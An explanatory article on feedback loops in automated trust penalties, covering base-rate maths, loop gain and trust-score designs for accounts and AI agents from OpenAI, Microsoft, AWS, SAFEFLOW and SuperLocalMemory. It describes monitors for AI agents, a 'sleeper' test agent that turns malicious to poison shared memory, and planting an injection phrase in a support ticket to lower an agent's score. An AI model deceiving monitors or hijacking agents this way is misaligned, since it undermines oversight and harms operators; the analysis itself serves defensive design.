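# Feedback loops and gaming in automated trust penalties

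## What an automated trust penalty is

An automated trust penalty is a reduction that software makes, on its own, in the standing of a user, an organisation, an email sender or an AI agent because a detection program has classed that party's conduct as suspicious. That standing determines what the party may do next. Banks apply such penalties to card customers, mail providers to senders, social platforms to people who post, and companies that sell access to AI models to their customers. An ordinary spam filter affects only the message it deletes, but a trust penalty stays on the record and affects the sender's later messages too.

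### Once round the loop

Suppose a security consultant uses an AI coding tool to look for weaknesses in a client's web server. The consultant is an account, which here means any person, organisation or AI agent with a trust score. The trust score is a running number or level that sums up the account's record. The consultant's requests are the conduct. A detector, an automated system that judges whether conduct breaks a rule, scans the requests, and one resembles preparation for an attack. The detector's positive output is a flag. The flag leads to a penalty, which is the amount taken off the trust score. A gate then sets the account's access based on its score. Accounts above a certain level get ordinary service, and those below it get slower answers, more refusals or no service at all.

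The loop closes because the gate changes what reaches the detector next, in two ways. First, users change their conduct. A consultant whose request fails will reword it, split it into pieces or try again from another account, and each of these can look like evasion. Second, many operators scrutinize accounts with low scores more closely, by inspecting more of their requests or applying a stricter rule, so the same conduct produces more flags.

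How often the first flag is wrong depends on the base rate, which is the share of accounts that break the rules, and the false positive rate, which is the chance that the detector flags an innocent account. Suppose 100 of an operator's 100,000 accounts break the rules, so the base rate is 0.1 percent. A detector that catches 80 of them and has a false positive rate of 1 percent will also flag 999 innocent accounts. About 7 percent of the 1,079 flagged accounts will have broken the rules.

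The more of an account's requests an operator inspects, the more likely the account is to be falsely flagged. If each inspected request carries a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, an innocent account with 100 inspected requests has roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag. With 1,000 inspected requests, the chance is 63 percent. An operator who responds to a flag by inspecting ten times as many requests therefore makes another false flag much more likely, even though the detector and the user are the same.

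### Loop gain

Loop gain, written g, is the average number of further penalties that one penalty causes, counting only those that would not have happened without it. If a spammer sends junk every day and receives a penalty every day, but each penalty would have come anyway, g is zero. Some of the penalties that count towards g may be deserved, since closer inspection after a penalty also finds real offences.

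One penalty causes g further penalties on average, those cause g² more, and so on. When g is below 1 the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

With g = 0.5, one penalty leads to a total of 2, including the original. With g = 0.9, the total is 10. At g = 1, each round adds as many penalties as the round before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. In practice, the growth stops when the score reaches its floor or the operator bans the account.

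The total rises steeply as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 takes it from 10 to 20. When g is high, the total also takes many rounds to build up. At g = 0.9, the original penalty and the next six rounds account for only about 5 of the eventual 10, so an operator who watches a new system for a few rounds will greatly underestimate the problem.

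The average gain can also be misleading. Suppose nine accounts in ten have a gain of 0.2 and the tenth has 0.95, perhaps because it is used for security work every day. The average gain is 0.275, which predicts about 1.4 penalties in total for each initial one. If initial penalties fall evenly across the accounts, the real average is 3.1, because each initial penalty on the tenth account leads to a total of 20. The gain g can also change, since a gate that tightens as the score falls can make each penalty lead to more new penalties than the one before it.

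### OpenAI's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI runs a loop of this kind for requests that touch on cyberattacks or on biological and chemical weapons. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a two-tier detector. A fast classifier flags content related to these subjects, and a second model classifies the generated answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. Accounts that reach defined risk thresholds may then go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI doesn't describe a single trust number, but the thresholds serve the same purpose. OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more strictly, inviting the user to apply for vetted access, removing access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, suspending the account or banning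 it.

Some of these settings directly change the detector's input. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests and includes more context in its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

The plainest public account of the loop is in the June 2026 version of an OpenAI help article. If OpenAI's automated systems classed a high volume of an account's recent requests as potentially risky, the company could apply additional checks to every request from that account to two of its GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, activity in Codex, the company's coding agent, could lead to checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks were temporary, but new potentially risky activity could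 extend them, so no single duration applied to everyone. A thumbs-down on a response would not lift them immediately.

By late July, OpenAI had rewritten *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. The article still says that a notice does not by itself mean a user broke a rule, but it no longer contains the passages on every request, effects across products or extension. These edits do not prove that OpenAI changed its practice. The June text is evidence of how OpenAI described the mechanism at that time, but it is not a reliable source for current policy.

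The article left open whether a finding by the additional check itself counted as new risky activity, and the gain of the June mechanism depends on the answer. If it did count, then after one cluster of false flags, every later request went through an extra check that could produce another false flag and renew the extra checking. If only the ordinary detector's flags counted, the extra checks delayed the user but caused few further penalties, except through the user's own reaction. Both versions of the article advise a user with a permitted request to try again with a narrower scope, but OpenAI's system card includes repeated attempts at exploit chaining (combining several software flaws into one attack) among the patterns that can bring enforcement. If the system counts a defender's retries towards such a pattern, users who follow the advice will lower their own standing.

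For software companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API (programming interface), the penalty can affect a whole organisation. Under the November 2026 wording of *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious traffic passes a threshold. If the organisation sends no safety identifier, a stable code for each of its end users, everyone in the organisation may lose access. If it does send one, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI does not state that review or warnings must come before it cuts off a whole organisation. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, so a firm that omits them risks letting one customer's conduct interrupt service for all the others.

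OpenAI's rules contain two different seven-day periods. For cybersecurity, OpenAI restricts access for seven days, and an organisation that believes the restriction is a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner. For biology and chemistry, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and OpenAI ends its access to the model if the requests continue past the warning period, which is usually seven days.

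The biology rules are harsher on the individual. OpenAI completely blocks an identifier after a violation it considers high-confidence, and it cannot currently unblock one, even if the violation was a false positive. Identifiers also don't fully protect the organisation, which can still lose all access after repeated violations. For ordinary accounts, OpenAI's warning emails include an appeal link, and people who cannot open the email can use an intake form.

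### The same loop for AI agents

Developers are now building trust scores for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as databases and email. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for a toolkit for governing groups of agents, describes a score from 0 to 1,000. The score combines five measures, with the most weight on policy compliance and security. One sample rule denies write operations to any agent that scores below 700, and an agent whose score drops below 300 automatically loses its authorisation. A separate monitor quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after too many calls in a minute, too many failures in a row or too many refused requests for capabilities.

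Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a similar design, explicitly drawn as a closed loop. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and assigns it to one of four tiers, from reading and listing only up to full access. An agent moves up only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window, but it moves down immediately if its safety measure falls below a floor or the system detects an injection, meaning text that tries to hijack the agent's instructions. To stop agents from switching back and forth between tiers, the system requires a score 5 points higher to enter a tier than to stay in it.

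Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make a more general proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which considers agents that hand tasks to other agents or to people. They argue that the authority granted with a task should not be static and that the delegator's model of trust may limit it. They also want contracts with automated penalties for breach. These contracts would also protect the party doing the work, with compensation if the delegator cancels and terms for renegotiation when outside events intervene. They observe that opaque delegation makes incompetence hard to tell from malice, which is a problem for any system that punishes breaches automatically.

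### Three dangers

The first danger is self-reinforcement, where a penalty produces further penalties against the same account. For example, in Microsoft's tutorial, the sample code that connects the monitor to the trust score records a new policy violation for every tool call an agent makes while in quarantine. An agent that retries once a minute would collect about 15 violations from a single quarantine, with no new misconduct beyond the retrying. A fuller example at the end of the tutorial checks for quarantine first and only logs the refused call, which removes the loop. The two versions differ in little more than the order of the steps, so a developer copying the first could easily miss the difference.

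Other loops are harder to spot because every part looks reasonable. In the AWS design, a human must approve high-risk actions by agents in the second tier, and the rate at which operators reject proposed actions caps the safety measure. If they reject 30 percent, the measure can't exceed 70. Agents in the third tier face no such approval step. Demotion from the third tier to the second therefore creates a new source of negative evidence, much as police sent to a district record more crime there. Even if that evidence is sound, the scores of agents in different tiers rest on different kinds of observation, so comparing them directly will favour the agent whose high-risk actions don't need approval.

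The second danger is a cascade, in which a penalty spreads to accounts that did nothing wrong. OpenAI's organisation-level revocation is one form of it. Microsoft deliberately builds in another. In the tutorial's example, an agent that violates a policy loses 50 points, and a neighbour, meaning an agent that has interacted with it, loses 7.5. Twenty neighbours that each lost that much would together lose 150 points, three times the offender's loss. AWS limits a delegated action to the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. This stops a distrusted agent from borrowing a trusted one's permissions, but it also lets one wrongly demoted agent restrict the work of every chain it belongs to.

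The third danger is deliberate triggering. Once a flag has consequences, people can hurt someone else by filing a false report or by planting material that sets off the detector. Under the AWS design, a single match with a known injection phrase in a tool call brings an instant block and a trust penalty. An outsider without access to an agent could therefore lower its score by putting such a phrase in a support ticket, if the agent then copied the ticket's text into a tool call.

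### Why operators use trust scores anyway

Judging each request by itself fails too, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who will patch them or from someone who will exploit them. Restrictions that ignore this difference have long hindered people working in good faith, as OpenAI argued in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A history or a verified identity can distinguish between users who make the same request.

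Serious harm also tends to take many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. The company expects an attacker seeking biological weapons to need repeated troubleshooting, which refusals and bans would disrupt. Its monitor caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. If misses were independent, a five-step cyberattack would go unnoticed about 3 times in 10,000. The real figure must be higher, since a disguise that works once will often work again. Even so, an operator who remembers earlier flags has more chances to stop the attack than one who starts afresh with every request.

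According to AWS, most teams give an agent either full access, which is risky, or read-only access, which wastes most of the agent's value. A score lets a team grant something in between and extend permissions as evidence comes in.

The score is still imprecise. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where the same skills are used for attack and defence. It has responded by expanding the programmes through which defenders can verify who they are and apply for wider access. OpenAI still monitors the defenders it admits, but it grants them access based partly on evidence that did not come from the detector.

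## How much trust one flag should cost

The penalty for a flag should depend on how much the flag raises the chance that the account is abusive. An operator can calculate this from the base rate of abuse, the detector's false positive rate, and the share of abusive accounts that the detector catches.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive. Each week, its detector flags each abusive account with probability 0.6 and each honest one with probability 0.02. In an average week, it raises 60 true flags and 198 false ones, so only 23 percent of flags are right.

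Raising the catch rate helps less than lowering the false positive rate. If the detector caught 90 of the 100 abusive accounts, 31 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false positive rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent instead would bring the figure to 75 percent. Axelsson made the same point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the other records, about 66 percent of its alarms will be right. If it catches only 70 percent of the intruders' records, the figure falls to 58 percent. If it still catches all 20 but raises a hundred times as many false alarms, the figure falls to about 2 percent.

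Real detectors can do far worse than the one in the example. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation, where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this, because benchmarks contain much more misuse than ordinary traffic does. For that reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the popular F1 score and reports how many harmful transcripts a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 percent of the harmless ones. That is a fair way to compare monitors, but a 10 percent false positive rate would be far too high for a trust penalty. In the example, it would mean 990 false flags a week, and even if the monitor caught all 100 abusive accounts, only 9 percent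 of its flags would be correct.

### Updating by odds

Odds give the same 23 percent and make a second flag easier to handle. Before any flag, the odds that an account is abusive are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier a flag is for an abusive account than for an honest one, is 0.6/0.02 = 30. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

(1/99) × 30 = 30/99.

Odds of 30 to 99 are a chance of 30/129, or 23 percent. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 30 again.

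A week without a flag is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41. Each such week cuts the odds of abuse by more than half.

| Evidence on one account | Odds of abuse | Chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One flag | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| One flag, then one quiet week | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| One flag, then four quiet weeks | 0.8 to 99 | 0.8% |
| Two independent flags in two weeks | 900 to 99 | 90% |

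The 90 percent figure holds only if an honest account's first false flag doesn't make a second more likely, but it often does. Suppose an honest company runs a backup script every Sunday and the detector mistakes it for data theft. The detector will almost certainly flag the script again the next Sunday, so the second flag adds almost no evidence of abuse. In a milder case, honest accounts with one false flag might have a 50 percent chance of another the week after. The second flag's likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the chance of abuse rises from 23 percent to only 27 percent. An operator who applies the full penalty twice is treating that 27 percent chance as if it were 90 percent, which is the reason for grouping flags with a shared cause into one penalty.

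The time between flags also matters. Over 52 weeks, an honest account in the example has a 28 percent chance of two or more false flags, even if the flags are independent. A rule of two strikes a year would therefore catch nearly 2,800 honest accounts.

### Scores built from counts and from fixed steps

Designers of trust scores for AI agents often use something simpler than a running calculation of odds. One option is the Beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, devised for online marketplaces. It estimates the share of an account's conduct that is good. With r good events and s bad ones, the score is

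(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A new account starts at 0.5 and has a score of 0.8 after seven good events and one bad one. If each week in the example counts as one event, an honest account settles near 0.98 and an abusive one near 0.4. An account that stays at 0.4 for a year is almost certainly abusive, so the score is not the chance that the account is honest.

Under this formula, a flag lowers trust less as the record grows. A new account's first flag takes it from 0.5 to 0.33. After 50 quiet weeks, the same flag takes an account from 0.981 to 0.962, a loss about one ninth as large. The new account loses more mostly because it starts at 0.5, which amounts to expecting a flag every other week, while the average account in the example gets one about every 39 weeks. An operator could instead add 37 imaginary good weeks to each new account's record. The account would then start at 0.974, the true average,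 and its first flag would take it to 0.95.

A single trust score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer and an account with 50 good and 50 bad events both score 0.5. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) therefore pairs the score with an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), where r and s are the counts of good and bad events. The uncertainty is 1 for the newcomer and about 0.02 for the other account. The system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) likewise returns a confidence figure whenever someone looks up an agent. With both numbers, a gate can give the newcomer limited access and send the other account for investigation.

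The other option is a fixed-step score, which adds a gain G for each clean event and subtracts a loss L for each flag. If the detector flags a share f of an account's events, the average change per event is

(1 − f)G − fL.

This is zero when f = G/(G + L), the break-even flag rate. An account with a higher flag rate loses trust on average, even if every flag is false.

Suppose the operator in the example adds 1 point for a quiet week and takes off 30 for a flag. The break-even rate is 1/31, or 3.2 percent. Honest accounts have a 2 percent flag rate, so they gain 0.38 points a week on average. If the operator doubles the loss to 60, the break-even rate falls to 1.6 percent. Honest accounts then lose 0.22 points a week on average, and the scores of the 9,900 honest accounts slowly fall towards the floor.

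Based on the odds, the penalty should be much smaller. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying, so a fixed-step score can track the odds exactly if a flag subtracts 3.4 points (the natural logarithm of 30) and a quiet week adds 0.9. The loss is then 3.8 times the gain, and the break-even rate is 21 percent, comfortably between the honest accounts' 2 percent and the abusive accounts' 60 percent.

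That penalty suits the typical honest account but can be wrong for an unusual one. A security consultant whose daily work resembles an attack might draw a false flag in 25 percent of weeks. Among such users the likelihood ratio is only 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so a flag is weak evidence, yet the standard penalty would keep lowering the consultant's score. An operator therefore needs separate false positive rates for the main kinds of legitimate use.

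### SAFEFLOW and SuperLocalMemory

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta score to decide which AI agents may see sensitive information. A language model checks whether each operation broke a rule. The score covers an agent's last 100 operations and gives more weight to those that involved more sensitive information. An agent that needs a higher level of trust must first score above a threshold, and the paper suggests 0.98.

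If every operation has a weight of 1, an agent with 100 operations scores 0.990 with no violations, 0.9804 with one and 0.971 with two, so it can still qualify with one violation. If the verifier wrongly found violations in 2 percent of an honest agent's operations, the agent would qualify only about 40 percent of the time. The formula also permits weights below 0.48, at which even 100 operations without a violation can't raise the score above 0.98.

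Demotion bypasses the score. After a single violation, the verifier immediately cuts the agent off from information at the level it mishandled. If the verifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of operations, an honest agent would be wrongly demoted every 50 operations on average, so the design is fair to honest agents only if the verifier almost never errs. Li and colleagues tested the whole system in 332 scenarios with built-in threats, and it eliminated unsafe actions by all ten models they tried. But they give no false positive rate for the verifier, and a test made up of threats can't show how often a compliant agent would lose trust during months of ordinary work.

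*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores AI agents that share a store of memories, to keep any agent from filling the store with false ones. Each agent starts at 1.0, and below 0.3 it can no longer write or delete. A verified recall adds 0.015, and flagged content subtracts 0.03. The system divides these fixed amounts by 1 + 0.01n after n signals, so the changes shrink as the record grows.

For these two signals, the break-even rate is 0.015/0.045, or 33 percent. The shrinking doesn't change this rate because it affects gains and losses alike. An honest agent could therefore keep its trust even with a very poor detector, but the system would be slow to stop a bad agent. It would take 27 content flags in a row to block a new agent, and about 290 to block one with 1,000 good signals, assuming the score can't rise above 1.

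Bhardwaj's published test doesn't show whether these steps work, because it used a Beta score that started at 0.667. Each agent performed 200 operations. Benign agents ended near 0.945, and one that wrote poisoned memories ended at 0.048. A "sleeper" agent behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. Counting its 100 good and 100 bad operations equally would have left it at 0.50, well above the blocking threshold, so the test probably gave extra weight to bad or recent events.

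One design allows a single violation in 100 operations, and the other allows a flag on every third event. Neither figure comes from a measured error rate. An operator who adopts either design should measure the detector's error rate before setting the steps or the threshold.

### Why trust should be easier to lose than to gain

Bhardwaj deliberately makes losses larger than gains, and the odds support this, because one flag in the example is as strong as 3.8 quiet weeks. Good conduct is also easy to fake. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. If gains were as large as losses, an attacker could offset each offence with one harmless act. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* warns that some actors repeatedly build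 up a reputation and then exploit it, and that detecting them requires comparing short-term with long-term behaviour.

Larger losses alone don't solve this. Under the odds-based point values, a year of quiet weeks would earn an account 47 points, enough to offset 13 flags. That calculation is right only if an honest account stays honest, but someone may steal or buy it. Giving little credit for trivial good conduct would partly help. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a string of tiny sales can't build much of a reputation.

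Steep penalties mainly hurt busy honest accounts, because the detector judges them more often. At 50 judgements a week, each with a 2 percent chance of error, an honest account draws at least one flag in 64 percent of weeks, against 60 percent for the abusive account in the example. If the operator deducts trust for every flag but restores it by the week, the busy account will keep losing trust while a quieter one with the same habits recovers. Bhardwaj's system even has a separate penalty of 0.025 for an unusual burst of activity.

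Raising trust after each clean event, or basing the score on the share of events that are flagged, would remove most of this bias. But either method would also let an attacker hide a few harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones. The share is probably the better measure for ordinary violations, but for very serious ones the operator should also look at the absolute number. The choice matters a great deal to companies that serve many users through one account. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bases its warnings to API customers on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". Its help article doesn't specify whether those thresholds are counts or shares.

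### Severity and temporary holds

Whether one flag is enough to act on depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the chance of abuse after the flag, H the harm that the action would prevent if the account is abusive, and C the cost to the account if it is honest. Acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C.

With p at 23 percent, H must be more than 3.3 times C. A one-day hold over a suspected theft of customer records could easily meet that test, but permanently closing a small firm's account over one suspected spam message would not.

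Some harm also happens too quickly for the operator to wait for a second flag. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can get stolen data back. They measured the window between an agent's first harmful commitment and the act that completes the harm. The median was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and 2 when malicious text in a tool's output had hijacked the agent.

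The need to act quickly justifies a temporary hold on an account, but not a lasting loss of trust. A real risk of serious harm in the near future is enough for a hold, because the operator can check the case and lift it. A lasting penalty affects the account long after the danger has passed, so it should require evidence that the account is abusive. If the check clears the account, the operator should restore both its access and its trust score.

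For less urgent cases, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. In its simulations, a simplified waiting-time rule did better than both a Bayes policy and "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals. Waiting lets the operator see whether more evidence arrives, which a fixed count of strikes doesn't account for.

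Meta tolerates several minor violations but acts immediately on grave ones. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) announced that restrictions on persistent violators would typically begin at the seventh violation, while terrorism, child exploitation and some other categories would still bring immediate consequences. Under Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), a user can lose their account for one sufficiently severe violation, but under *Restricting accounts* (2024), the first strike for most violations brings only a warning. In the 10,000-account example, a limit of seven flags in a year would catch about one honest account if errors are independent. The average abusive account would take about 12 weeks to reach that limit, which is tolerable for spam but not for terrorism.

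Bickert supports the change with the finding that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes don't violate the rules again within 60 days, and reads this as a sign that most people respond well to a warning. The figure could also have arisen without any effect from warnings, since an honest account in the example that had just received a false flag would have an 84 percent chance of no further flag in 60 days, with or without a warning. A designer can learn more from Bickert's statement that the old 30-day blocks made violation trends harder to spot and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer.

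European law also favours warnings and temporary measures for repeated offences. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period.

SAFEFLOW's demotion rule gets severity backwards in one respect, because an agent loses more trust when the information it misuses is less sensitive. Level 0 is the most trusted, and a violation sets the agent's level to one more than that of the information it misused. An agent at level 2 drops to level 3 if it misuses sensitive level-2 information, but to level 6 if it misuses text from an untrusted web page at level 5.

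Operators can't rely on appeals to undo lasting penalties that they impose too readily. In the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about one appeal for every 29 bans, and roughly 11 percent of the appeals succeeded. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned, and the total includes bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported location.

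## How one penalty leads to more penalties

A calculation that holds the false positive rate constant leaves out how one penalty can make the next more likely. Take the same operator, with 9,900 honest accounts and a detector that flags 2 percent of them each week. Suppose the operator blocks any account that draws three flags in 12 weeks. If an honest account's weekly risk stays at 2 percent regardless of earlier flags, the rule blocks about 15 honest accounts. If each flag doubles the risk of the next, so that the weekly risk goes from 2 to 4 to 8 percent, the rule blocks about 102.

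Each of these figures is 1 minus the chance of fewer than three flags. The chance of no flag is 0.98¹² = 0.785 in both cases. With a constant risk, the chance of exactly one flag is 12 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹ = 0.192, and the chance of exactly two is 66 × 0.02² × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.0216, where 66 is the number of ways to pick two weeks out of 12.

If each flag doubles the weekly risk of another, the chance of a week without a flag is 0.98 before the first flag, 0.96 between the first and the second, and 0.92 after the second. Adding up every possible timing over 12 weeks gives a probability of 0.98¹² − 0.96¹² = 0.172 for exactly one flag and 0.0330 for exactly two.

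| Flags in 12 weeks | Risk stays at 2% | Risk doubles after each flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| One | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Two | 2.16% | 3.30% |
| Three or more | 0.154% | 1.03% |
| Honest accounts blocked | 15 | 102 |

The loop catches almost no additional abusive accounts, because the rule already catches 99.7 percent of them without it. The chance that an abusive account gets fewer than three flags is 0.4¹² + 12 × 0.6 × 0.4¹¹ + 66 × 0.6² × 0.4¹⁰ = 0.003. Meanwhile, the loop raises the share of blocked accounts that are honest from 13 percent to about half.

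A loop gain well below 1 does not guarantee safety if the gate counts flags. In this example, an account has five or six weeks left in the window on average after its first flag, and 2 extra percentage points of weekly risk cause only about 0.1 extra flags in that time. This gain of 0.1 should raise the total number of flags by about a tenth. But a block takes three flags, each of them unlikely, and the loop doubles the chance of the second and quadruples the chance of the third. Those two increases alone would multiply blocks by eight, close to the nearly sevenfold rise in the table.

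### Tracing the path back to the detector

An operator can find loops by listing everything that uses the trust score, or uses something derived from it, such as an access tier or a count of past flags. The list will probably include rate limits, refusal thresholds, rules for choosing what to inspect, and the store of training data. It should also include human reviewers who see the score while they judge a case. The operator can then trace what each item on the list changes until the path either returns to the detector or ends. The path probably ends at a penalty that only removes a badge from a profile. A penalty that slows an AI agent's requests may lead back to the detector if the agent reacts by sending them again.

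Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted loops by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into. A decision can change who turns up to be judged, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, how their cases turn out, or which data train the next model. For trust penalties, five routes matter most:

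- The operator inspects low-trust accounts more closely.
- The detector uses the score as an input.
- The restriction changes how the account behaves.
- Old flags become training labels for the next detector.
- Penalised parties learn what the detector catches.

The general way to test whether one penalty leads to more is to cut one link in a copy of the system, run the same traffic through it and count how many penalties disappear. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test by Chapman and colleagues, who ran a crime-prediction program on data in which crime was spread evenly and at random. Clear hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but none formed when they removed the feedback.

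Recorded traffic can't test every link between one penalty and the next, because it already contains users' reactions to the penalties they received at the time. If the restriction had been different, they would have sent different requests. Testing how those reactions lead to more penalties requires a live comparison or a simulated user.

All of these tests depend on good logs. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) criticizes existing studies of feedback loops for having only partial data, and calls for records of every turn of the loop: what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how retraining used their reactions. For a trust system, that means storing the score before each verdict, the reason for inspecting the event, the restriction in force, and any later use of the verdict as a training label. The reason for inspection is the easiest to forget, but without it nobody can tell which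 flags came from routine checks and which came from closer monitoring of a distrusted account.

### Closer inspection finds more

Suppose each flag adds a month in which the operator inspects 600 of an account's requests instead of 100. At the earlier rate of one false flag per 1,000 inspected requests, the 500 extra inspections cause 0.5 extra flags on average, so this route alone has a loop gain of 0.5.

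The best-known analysis of this loop is about police patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied programs that send officers to the places with the most recorded crime and then add whatever those officers discover to the records. They modelled such a program as an urn of coloured balls. There are two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one officer. Each neighbourhood has its own colour, and the mix of colours stands for the program's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day goes as follows:

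1. The program draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. The officer may discover a crime there, with a probability that depends on the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. The program puts the ball back and, if the officer discovered a crime, adds another ball of the same colour.

The program learns nothing that day about the neighbourhood the officer did not visit.

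If the two crime rates are equal, the mix settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The program may end up sending the officer to A nine days in ten even though B has just as much crime, and more data will not correct the imbalance.

If the rates differ, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols, however small the difference. Suppose the officer would discover a crime on 60 percent of days spent in A and 40 percent of days spent in B. While the urn is evenly mixed, new balls arrive in the ratio 60 to 40, which matches the difference in crime. But once 60 percent of the balls in the urn are for A, the officer also visits A more often. New balls then arrive in the ratio 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, so 69 percent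 are for A. These raise A's share of the urn, which raises its share of new balls again. The program counts the difference in crime twice, because the officer finds more crime per visit to A and also visits A more often.

The loop can occur even if the officer makes no mistakes. Every crime in the model is real, so a detector with no false positives would not prevent it.

Ensign and colleagues also considered crimes that residents report, which reach the records wherever the officer happens to be. They found that reports weaken the runaway but can't entirely remove it. To continue the example, suppose residents report 0.3 crimes a day in A and 0.2 in B, and each report adds a ball. The long-run share x of A balls must then equal A's share of the new balls:

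x = (0.6x + 0.3)/(0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) + 0.5).

The solution is 69 percent, which is far from total runaway but still above the correct 60 percent. If residents report twice as much, the share falls only to 65 percent. Reports have a larger effect when the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, because they then bring the split back to half and half.

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the discoveries that add balls to the urn. The more likely the program was to send the officer to a neighbourhood, the larger the share of discoveries from there it should discard. With two neighbourhoods, it can draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. When 90 percent of the balls are A's, the program keeps one in ten discoveries from A and nine in ten from B. New balls for A then arrive at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 and new balls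 for B at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4. The first two factors have the same product in both cases, so the new balls arrive in the true ratio of 60 to 40. Because the correction only filters the input, it also works with a prediction program whose internals the police can't change.

A trust system rarely needs to discard flags, because it can divide the number of flags by the number of requests inspected. An account with 6 flags from 600 inspected requests has the same flag rate as one with 1 flag from 100. This works if the operator picks requests at random within each account. If the operator picks the most suspicious-looking requests, the flag rate will be too high for the accounts where it is most selective. Neither discarding flags nor using a flag rate helps once inspection stops altogether, as it does for a blocked account that sends nothing.

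An operator can test for this loop by inspecting the same small random share of every account's requests, whatever its score. If low-trust accounts have more flags overall but the same flag rate as other accounts within the random sample, the closer inspection explains the difference. At a false flag rate of 0.1 percent, 100,000 sampled requests from honest accounts will yield only about 100 flags, so the test will usually have to compare large groups of accounts.

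### What later tests found about the policing loop

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 by 500 feet. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers weren't told which.

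Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analyst's, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar or lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 10.7 percent against 10.3 in the analyst's in one division, 5.6 against 7.0 in another and 8.5 against 14.9 in the third. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly, and Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested.

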